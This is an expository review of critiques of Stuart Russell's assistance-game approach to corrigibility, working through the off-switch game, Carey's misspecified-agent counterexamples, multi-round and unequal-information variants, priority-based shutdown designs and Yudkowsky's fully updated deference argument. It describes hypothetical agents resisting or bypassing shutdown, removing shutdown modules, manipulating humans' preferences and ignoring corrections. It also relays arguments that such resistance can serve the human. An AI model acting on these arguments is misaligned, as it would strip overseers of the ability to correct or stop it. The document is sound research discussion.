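# Critiques of Stuart Russell's assistance-game approach to corrigibility and value learning

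## Russell's proposal and the off-switch result that critics dispute

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the model with colleagues there. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he made it the basis of a general proposal for keeping very capable AI systems under human control. Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the result that a machine has a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they prefer and treats their decisions as evidence of their preferences. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have since disputed how widely that result applies, and whether a machine could learn human preferences from behaviour well enough for the proposal to work.

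### The case against fixed objectives

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down an objective and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. The objective is often a reward function (or utility function), a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this model "a mistake". It works for Go, where designers can state the aim exactly, but he argues that outside such artificial settings there is very little chance that anyone will state human objectives completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine will pursue a wrong objective more effectively. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is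 to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

A fixed objective also gives the machine a reason to stay on. Russell's slogan for this is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine can achieve almost no goal while it is off, so even a system with no survival instinct can gain by disabling its off switch.

In place of the standard model he proposes three principles, which Rohin Shah sets out in a summary of the book for the Alignment Newsletter:

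1. The machine's sole aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

"Behave" covers a great deal here. Russell counts choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions as evidence, and even artifacts and social structures.

### The assistance game

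Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these ideas into a game between a human and an agent (in AI, anything that perceives and acts). They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, after inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring someone's reward function from their behavior. Both players receive the human's reward as their payoff, but only the human knows the reward function. At each step, each player observes the state of the world, chooses an action, and sees what the other did.

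An agent can share a person's payoff without copying their tastes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to have coffee ready for that person, not to want coffee itself. The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach the agent, as an example from the paper shows. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. An agent that began with every possible weighting equally likely, and took her choice at face value, would conclude that she clearly favours paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the agent concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

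The agent's prior and its human model determine what it learns from any such move. The prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible human reward functions before it sees evidence. The human model is its assumption about how a person's preferences, beliefs and mistakes produce behaviour. Russell uses chess to explain why the agent needs a human model. The loser of a game made a bad move somewhere, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

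The agent's prior, its model of the human or the set of reward functions it considers can be wrong in a way the agent cannot detect. Such an error is called misspecification. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the 2016 paper, gave the example of Facebook, whose systems measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. If every reward function an agent considers leaves out regret, the agent cannot learn that regret matters, however long it observes people.

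### Four conditions for a shutdown button

The question of what a machine ought to do about its off switch is slightly older than the assistance game. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the subject its name. Corrigibility is the willingness to be shut down or corrected, without resisting it or seeking to bring it about. For the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button they laid down four conditions:

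1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only in so far as those agents obey shutdown commands too.

A fifth condition adds that the agent should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Soares and colleagues knew of no reward function that met all five. The obvious attempt is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down on command. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by blocking the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, and an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. If the reward exactly matches what the agent would have earned by carrying on, the agent is indifferent to shutdown and has no positive reason to keep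 the button working.

Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, and doubted that this would help. They published this objection to Russell's line of thought before the formal result that supports it appeared. In an example they admit is too simple, programmers build an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and count on voicing their own dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy humans more, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

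### The off-switch game

That result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers as the CIRL paper. The paper changes the shutdown problem in two ways. Its agent exists to serve the human's reward function, and it does not know what that function is. The off-switch game is a one-round assistance game in which the agent is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent moves first and has three options.

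- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Both players get U.
- It can shut itself down. Both get 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the agent off, for a payoff of 0.

The off-switch game lets the machine choose whether anyone can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that the aim was to measure its incentive to bypass oversight, which requires giving the machine a move that avoids oversight.

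Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then pays U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is to say the larger of U and 0 every time. Writing E for the average over the agent's probabilities, the three options are worth

- acting: E[U]
- shutting down: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average cannot fall below E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability, however small, to the action being good and some to its being bad. Researchers call leaving a decision to the human in this way "deference".

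The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If a lightning strike disabled the agent at random instead, the expected value of waiting would be only a fraction of E[U], which cannot exceed the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value for a decision-maker. Their agent also has no reason to switch itself off, so within the game it meets the first three of the 2015 conditions. The game does not address the fourth because it contains no move for building another agent.

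*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) goes through the figures in Russell's hotel-booking example from *Human Compatible*. An assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

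### When the human makes mistakes

A two-outcome example helps show what happens when the human can err. Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, while shutting down yields 0. Waiting for a rational human has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because she always blocks the bad outcome.

If the human errs at a rate e in both directions, sometimes stopping a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 2.4(1 − e) − 2e, or 2.4 − 4.4e. This stays above the 0.4 from acting until e reaches about 45%, so an agent this uncertain will defer to a human who chooses only slightly better than chance.

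If the agent's confidence that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.95, it tolerates very little human error. Acting is now worth 3.55 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.05e, so the agent stops deferring once the error rate e passes about 6%. In Neth's more lopsided version of the hotel example, the hotel is worth anything from −10 to +90. Booking is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5, so the assistant books without asking if her error rate is above about 1.2%. The human could be the same in all these cases. Whether the agent defers depends on how uncertain it is and on its opinion of her judgement, and a confident agent defers only if it thinks she is very reliable.

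Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more lifelike picture of error. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). She seldom errs when much is at stake and often errs when little is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

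σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her choices track the action's value, and that gain grows with the agent's uncertainty. An agent with no uncertainty at all has nothing to gain, and it will wait only for a human who never errs.

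Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this refusal to defer is sometimes correct. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also don't think designers should make an agent as uncertain as possible to keep it deferential. In their simulations, the human benefited most when the agent was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available to it.

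### What the result assumes

The guarantee in the rational case depends on several conditions. The agent must start with the true probabilities for U and be right about how the human decides. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) stresses this condition, since a misspecified agent can be wrong about the reward and stay wrong. The game has a single round and, as Rohin Shah observes, ends as soon as the human has chosen, so the agent never has to consider what it might learn or do later. The human knows at least as much as the agent about whether the action is good, because she sees U itself. Asking her takes no time or effort and does not change what she wants, and her feedback is the agent's only source of information about the objective. Neth adds that the agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its probabilities by the standard rule.

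Critics have built games that relax these assumptions one at a time. A separate line of criticism concerns the agent's uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns.

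## Formal games in which the agent does not defer

Critics have built two kinds of games in which the agent overrides the human, and they support different conclusions about Russell's proposal. In one kind, the agent has false beliefs about what the human wants, so overriding her can leave her much worse off. In the other, the agent's beliefs are correct, and it sometimes overrides her because doing so raises her expected payoff.

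### A sign error in the reward function

Carey devised the games that involve false beliefs. In the first, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the agent infers what it can about θ from the recommendation before choosing.

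In 10% of cases a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty agent calculates that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human can tell it about θ will change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than the 2 she can hope to gain, so her expected payoff is negative however she plays, and about −1.05 with her best strategy.

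Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the agent has set out on the risky path but before any harm is done. The faulty agent ignores the order to shut down because it values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it requires correct beliefs, and the agent's formula for interpreting θ is wrong.

Hard-coding obedience helps. If the agent must shut down when told to, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. She gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The faulty agent takes the risky path because it expects her to share its view of that action. But it also allows for a small chance, under 1%, that she will give a wrong order. When Carey adds a route that bypasses the shutdown button, the faulty agent therefore takes it as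 a precaution, and the average is again a loss of 2.5.

### Paying the agent to shut down

As Soares and colleagues had warned, an agent will seek shutdown if the reward for it is too large. When Carey sets the reward at 100 in the published version of his paper, both the sound agent and the faulty one shut down, and the human gets 0 in every case.

Soares and colleagues also considered an exactly matched reward, called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, this reward equals what the agent expects to earn by carrying on once it has reached the button. If going around the button loses the agent 0.01 in reward, the faulty agent goes to the button, the human shuts it down, and she can again average 0.9. But if going around earns it 0.01, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to some other use, it goes around and the game has a negative value again. The human's safety therefore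 depends on a reward that nobody designed. Carey notes that the same small gain could lead the agent to remove its own shutdown mechanism.

A designer could instead match the reward to what the agent would get by avoiding the button. The agent would then be exactly indifferent, so its preferences often wouldn't determine what it does. Letting the human's order break the tie would make the agent defer whenever shutdown was possible, which Carey thinks defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

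Carey returned to the subject with Tom Everitt of DeepMind in *Human Control* (2023). They argue that utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but gives it no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, to make sure the human gives the right instruction, or to avoid building other agents that won't shut down. A refinement called causal indifference deals with the equipment and the other agents, but still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. As of 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that made a system accept correction in every plausible toy example.

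### Can the agent notice that its model is wrong?

Some of the assistance game's developers had already studied faulty models. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered an agent that receives an order at each step and may disobey it. They proved that if the agent's model is correct, the best such agent never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, and that it should obey blindly only if the human is perfectly rational. But they thought it "almost certain" that any real agent's model of human preferences would be incorrect. They found that an agent whose model leaves out something the human cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient.

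They therefore proposed that the agent follow orders for a trial period and then test how well its model predicts the orders it received. The agent starts to use its own judgement if the predictions are good, and defers from then on if they are poor.

Carey's counterexample is an agent that cannot tell two actions apart and gives them the same label. The human always chooses the better action, but the agent performs the worse one whenever it acts on that label. Because it sees only the label, it predicts her choice perfectly during the trial, passes the check, and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every later order to shut down while its records show a perfect prediction score.

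Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem holds when the designers have made no mistakes, and "The Off-Switch Game" does not seem to claim more than that. "Should Robots be Obedient?", a 2017 paper that shares three of its authors, warns that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." One can also object that any method fails if implemented badly. Carey answers that a shutdown button is for occasions when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of serious errors.

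Carey asks instead for a small, simple shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and whose code people could verify rigorously. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when much else is misspecified. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, though he does not construct one. He objects to relying on uncertainty alone for shutdown, and someone could accept that objection and still use assistance games to learn what people want.

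### More rounds, human error and costly questions

The agents in the remaining games have no false beliefs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing two assumptions of the original game: that it lasts one round and that human feedback is free.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The agent doesn't know these values. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left and an untried action that might be good, it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next. By ignoring the order, it earns the human up to 99 instead of 0.

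The agent can have reason to disobey because the human can only say yes or order a shutdown, so the order might only mean "not that action". Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this. The human can then reject a proposal and leave the agent on, and if she is rational, she will order a shutdown only when the agent has nothing worthwhile left to offer. An agent that understands this has no reason to disobey.

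The repair depends on her being rational, which becomes less plausible as the game gets longer. The agent may propose a plan with many steps and branches, and people judge such plans less reliably than single actions. If she wrongly rejects good plans 10% of the time, an agent that knows this will sometimes overrule her. She could reduce her errors by approving only plans that consult her before each small step, but then the number of questions grows with the number of rounds.

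Questions take time and attention. In Neth's hotel example, asking Alice was worth 8 more than booking outright, so the assistant should stop asking once the time and attention a question takes are worth more than 8 to her. In his lopsided version, the threshold is 0.5. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when messages carry a penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They advise a person who values her supervisory role not to penalise messages.

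*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a caveat in the original off-switch paper. If the agent can learn from another source what it would learn by deferring to the human, it may prefer to disable the switch, get that information, and only then decide.

### When the human and the agent know different things

Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, drop only the original game's assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows.

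In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code for the job, which is compatible with either the old version ("legacy" code) or the new one ("modern" code), and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

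| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose first that the agent always waits for her decision. On version 1.0 she faces +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she says yes. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4. When the code is modern, the user says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which contributes 5/4. The total is 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. When the agent always waited, a user of version 1.0 turned down good code because she couldn't distinguish it from code that would crash her computer. If the agent asks only about modern code, she can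 infer from being asked that the code is modern.

If the human knows everything the agent knows, always deferring is an optimal policy. If the agent knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. One might expect that telling the human more would always move the agent towards deferring, but Garber and colleagues show that this is false. In a variant there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely kinds of code:

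| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the agent's best policy is always to wait for her approval. She approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, always waiting yields 7/6, but the agent can get 4/3, the best possible, by running code A without asking and waiting only on code B. Her extra knowledge makes it possible to run the code in every case except the one worth −5. For this to work, a user of version 1.0 must refuse whenever the agent asks, so the agent must run code A, which would benefit her, without asking.

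Giving the agent less information or letting it send messages can also make it defer less. In one family of examples, adding a single possible message takes the agent from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. If it can report everything it has observed, however, always deferring is optimal again. Garber and colleagues show that good intentions and a rational human are not enough to guarantee deference, and that the obvious remedies can reduce it, but they leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

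### Whether strict corrigibility is desirable

The human is better off in expectation when these agents act without asking, so it is odd to call their behaviour a failure. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be corrigible but almost useless. The failures in the 100-round game are also fairly mild. The agent ignores an order to shut down, but it pauses and proposes something else instead of carrying out the action the human has just rejected. On this view, it is more useful to ask how close an agent is to being corrigible than whether it meets a strict definition.

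*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, also loosens the definition. It makes the desired behaviour depend on circumstances and drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, it might be right for the agent to encourage people to turn it off.

Garber and colleagues still give a reason for concern, which is that the payoff the players act to maximise may not capture everything the human cares about. An agent that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff could then be doing something she would object to. This raises Carey's problem again, because the case for letting an agent use its judgement is only as good as its model of her. An agent with a sign error would justify its disobedience in the same way as an agent with a correct model, by saying that it served her.

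### Designs that give shutdown its own priority

Two designs from 2025 do not rely on uncertainty to make the agent obey shutdown orders. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. The first function gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting down unasked.

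Nayebi proves that in a single round of the game with unequal information, every optimal policy waits for the human, whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. In the file-deletion game, always waiting would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the agent could not send messages. Nayebi's agent can send them, so it could truthfully report the type of code, and the human could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2.

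Deference doesn't ensure that the human benefits, and Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. For that he borrows conditions from Carey and Everitt, who proved that an agent leaves the human no worse off than a neutral baseline if three things hold:

- It shuts down when told to.
- The human is vigilant, meaning that she orders a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her, given what she knows.
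- Shutting the agent down does no harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Nayebi's design ensures the first and assumes the other two. It is a strong assumption that a busy person will stay vigilant, especially since the agent seeks her approval for every action and the model doesn't account for the attention this takes.

A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create copies of themselves. If the agent learns its five functions with small errors and plans almost optimally, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible stays below a bound that grows with those errors. The bound also applies to the copies because the design requires them to inherit the same five functions. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the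 result will ever misbehave, although an auditor can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. The error bound makes Carey's worry a question of measurement, because designers must still find signals for deference, truthfulness and the rest that remain accurate in situations new to the agent.

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent uncertain about the human's preferences in ordinary tasks but treat shutdown separately. In 1,000 simulated games, an agent that learned only a single best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred, which supports Russell's view that uncertainty matters. For shutdown, they require that the agent never block a shutdown the human has ordered, that it never cause one she hasn't ordered, and that her preferences about the task and about shutdown be independent. They prove that an agent can meet all three requirements only if the value it places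 on shutting down depends on her current order.

A finite bonus for obeying the shutdown order would have to grow with the amount of work at stake, since a bonus of 50 outweighs four tasks worth 10 each but not six. An infinite bonus would swamp the differences between tasks and leave the agent unable to choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the order and considers the task only to break ties.

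Their proof assumes that people can err in judging tasks but never in ordering a shutdown, because "shut down" is supposedly simple enough for anyone to understand. This assumption is more plausible for an emergency stop than for a decision about whether a long, complicated plan has gone wrong. They also leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system, and their model does not include time. They acknowledge that an agent that plans ahead might accept a worse result now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

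## The argument that an agent stops deferring once it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants. An assistance game is meant to reduce that uncertainty, so an agent that learns well will have less and less reason to let anyone overrule it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a co-author of the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper, thinks it is a serious flaw that the agent stops deferring once it has learned enough. His argument appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The title refers to the problem of keeping an agent deferential when it expects to learn all it can about its goal and then act on what it has learned. An agent that knows what the human wants hardly needs her supervision, but Yudkowsky argues that the agent may learn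 the wrong goal, and that it has a reason to resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

### Three candidate goals and six policies

Yudkowsky begins with a case that favours deference. The agent thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best possible under all three. The agent also believes that the human's behaviour depends on which function is correct, and that she would do fairly well by that function if left to herself.

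The agent comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it. Then it sees the human walking towards the off switch. She wouldn't do that if U₁ were correct, so the agent rules it out and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It has five options:

1. Carry on with U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue the best compromise between U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let the human pursue whatever she actually values.

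Let c be the outcome of the compromise, and let h₂ and h₃ be the outcomes the human would reach alone if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The agent prefers shutting down to compromising when

½·U₂(c) + ½·U₃(c) < ½·U₂(h₂) + ½·U₃(h₃)

The agent's compromise is a single outcome that has to serve in both cases, whereas the human acts on the correct function and so reaches a different outcome in each. She can therefore do better than the compromise even if she is much less capable than the agent.

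In a made-up example, the best score the agent could achieve under the correct function is 1. If it guesses between U₂ and U₃, it scores 1 when right and −0.4 when wrong, an average of 0.3. The compromise scores 0.4 in either case. The human acting alone scores 0.6, so the agent shuts down.

The inequality doesn't hold for every set of candidates. Yudkowsky notes that if U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people are likely to do. For the agent to defer, the candidates must conflict more sharply than that, and the human's actions must score well on the correct one.

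Yudkowsky then adds a sixth policy, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can about which function is correct, and acts on what it has learned. This combines the human's knowledge with the agent's greater ability. If the delay reduces the score by 0.1, the policy scores 0.9, compared with 0.6 for shutting down, so the agent resists. It would accept shutdown only if the delay reduced the score by more than 0.4.

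The original off-switch game has no such policy because it gives the agent no other way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation themselves.

So far the agent's resistance benefits the human, who gets 0.9 instead of 0.6. But suppose her real values are not among the three candidates. The agent gathers its evidence, settles on the candidate that fits best and pursues it. It still expects a score of 0.9, but the result might be worth 0.05 by her standards. It reasons the same way in both cases, so it cannot tell whether it is helping or harming her.

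Scott Alexander gives a cartoon version of this argument in his Astral Codex Ten essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People trying to shut it down argue that if they take over, whatever they make will at least be the right colour. The agent asks them what that colour is, and once they say red, it has no further reason to defer to them.

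### Why a later update matters now

Yudkowsky's argument leaves little room for a safe early period in which the agent is still unsure and people can correct it. In the example, the agent resists while it still thinks U₂ and U₃ equally likely. To have a reason to resist, it only needs to know that it will find out which function to settle on if it keeps running.

Yudkowsky generalizes the argument by letting T stand for the utility function the agent would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. If people can predict that the agent will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently capable agent can predict this too. A consistent Bayesian reasoner already acts on whatever it can predict about its later beliefs, so the agent will be as corrigible or incorrigible as one that had T as a fixed goal from the start. Yudkowsky thinks an agent that reasons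 as well as a bright human could make this prediction, and that a less capable one might too.

The example also shows that uncertainty about someone's values is not enough to make an agent defer. The off-switch theorem gives the agent a positive reason to wait only if it thinks the action might be bad. Here the action is staying on to learn, which beats shutting down by 0.3 whether U₂ or U₃ is correct. The agent is therefore certain about this decision even though it doesn't know what the human values. If she objects, the agent will attribute her objection to error, because neither candidate gives her a reason to object.

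A post on the forum LessWrong, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, proposes a better measure of what makes such an agent cautious. If P_t stands for the agent's beliefs at time t, its expected information gain over the next m steps is

E[KL(P_{t+m} ‖ P_t)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the present beliefs approximate the later ones. Suppose the agent is split evenly between two utility functions. If one question would settle the matter, the expected gain is one bit. If no observation could ever settle it, the gain is zero, although the agent is just as uncertain. It will then act on the average of the two functions as though that were its known goal. The post adds that the expected gain falls to zero fairly quickly as the agent goes about its business, so any caution that depends on it is temporary. The prospect of learning can make an agent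 careful about what it does, but in Yudkowsky's example it is also what makes staying on worth more than shutting down.

### Making the values unobservable

A designer might try to restore deference by making the agent believe it can never find out whether U₂ or U₃ is correct. The agent would then gain nothing by staying switched on to investigate. Yudkowsky replies that this undermines the conditions that originally made the agent defer.

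The agent was willing to defer to the human because it believed she would act one way if U₂ were correct and another way if U₃ were. But if her behaviour depends on which function is correct, the agent can learn the function by watching her.

Suppose instead that she behaves the same way in both cases, so the agent learns nothing by watching her. If her behaviour scores 0.6 under either function, then there is an outcome worth 0.6 under both, and a more capable agent can probably find one worth 0.7. Its compromise is then no longer limited to 0.4, so it has no reason to shut down.

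The designer could also make the correct utility function independent of human behaviour. The agent would then have no reason to think that the human would serve that function well. It would eventually conclude that no more evidence was coming and maximise the weighted average Σ P(i)·Uᵢ. That average is an ordinary fixed utility function, so the agent would have the usual incentive to keep anyone from interfering.

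### Changing the prior

If people discovered that an agent was converging on the wrong T, they might try to give it a different prior, one that leads to better values. The agent would evaluate this change using its existing prior, which leads to T, so it would resist the change for the same reason that an agent with a fixed goal resists a new goal.

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the essay that introduced the 100-round off-switch game, describes the limitation as the agent having only one level of corrigibility. An assistance-game agent lets people correct its beliefs about its objective, but it has no comparable reason to let them correct the rules it uses to form those beliefs. The commenter would like corrigibility "at arbitrary meta-levels", but suspects that researchers lack the mathematical tools to define it.

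MIRI researchers still considered the problem unsolved in 2025. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The material describes three ways in which an agent that learns its preferences from people can go wrong:

- It removes the machinery that adjusts its preferences.
- It manipulates people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy.
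- It works out where its learning will end, and then ignores people who say they made a mistake in setting it up.

MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, one of them a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no one had a really good idea.

In the comments on the post, some readers object that MIRI's reasoning relies on expected-utility theory, which they say describes people, animals and current AI systems badly. If they are right, the argument may not predict much about real machines. But the off-switch theorem also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, so the objection would weaken Russell's result too.

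Yudkowsky suggests that a solution would require the agent to treat an attempted shutdown as evidence that its judgement will be worse than people's even after it has learned everything it can. But an agent able to take in this evidence will normally update on it and then trust the updated beliefs. He compares the state of mind the agent would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is excellent at predicting people, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. The agent would have to believe something similar about all its conclusions about value, with shutting down as the one exception. Yudkowsky offers the comparison as a direction for research and doesn't claim to have a design.

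### When resisting shutdown is the right decision

In the example, resisting shutdown raises the human's score from 0.6 to 0.9 if her values are among the agent's candidates. The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov bases a reply on this case. He points out that Yudkowsky's agent assigns zero probability to the human's true utility function, and says that any advocate of Russell's approach would insist on a prior that includes it. Given such a prior, he argues, the human is better off when the agent refuses a shutdown that would in fact be bad for her. If the agent is wrong about that, it has made a mistake, and more capable agents should make fewer mistakes.

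Vendrov thinks the argument mixes together two other problems. The first is that a prior covering every possible computer program is easy to describe, but a real agent might find it intractable to reason with. The second is that keeping beliefs accurate and well calibrated takes resources, and under competition developers may favour systems that get things done over systems that judge their own uncertainty well. He doesn't argue that Russell's approach will work, and says it may have other problems that no one can solve. He wants its critics to state those problems directly.

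Vendrov's claim that capable agents make fewer mistakes is plausible for mistakes about the world. It doesn't extend to mistakes in the prior, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. His reply therefore works only for someone who already has a good prior, and Yudkowsky wants a safeguard for people who don't.

Rohin Shah had reached a similar verdict in 2019, both on this argument and on Carey's games with faulty agents. He thinks both problems arise only when the agent's beliefs about the reward are wrong. An agent with correct beliefs would know, by the time it had nothing left to learn, that people want to stay alive and be happy, so maximising its best estimate should turn out well. The criticisms are worrying if no one can give the agent even a reasonable prior, but he calls that "quite a strong claim". He adds that a mistaken model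 of the human might cause the same failure as a mistaken prior. Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that the agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, and should consider more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones fail.

Shah also doubts that resisting shutdown is always harmful. An agent confident only that doing nothing is safe could disable the switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it understood why she wanted it off. Shah considers this "hardly a catastrophic outcome". The agent in the 100-round game behaves in much the same way when it pauses after an order to shut down. But Shah's argument applies only while the agent is still watching. If its candidates are all wrong, it will eventually act on one of them, and by then the human will have no working switch.

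A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* is also unconvinced by Yudkowsky's argument. The commenter sees other obstacles to using uncertainty to control a superintelligent AI, but thinks that without those obstacles it would be fine for the system to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. Such a system would be "aligned but not corrigible".

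### Value learning in the limit

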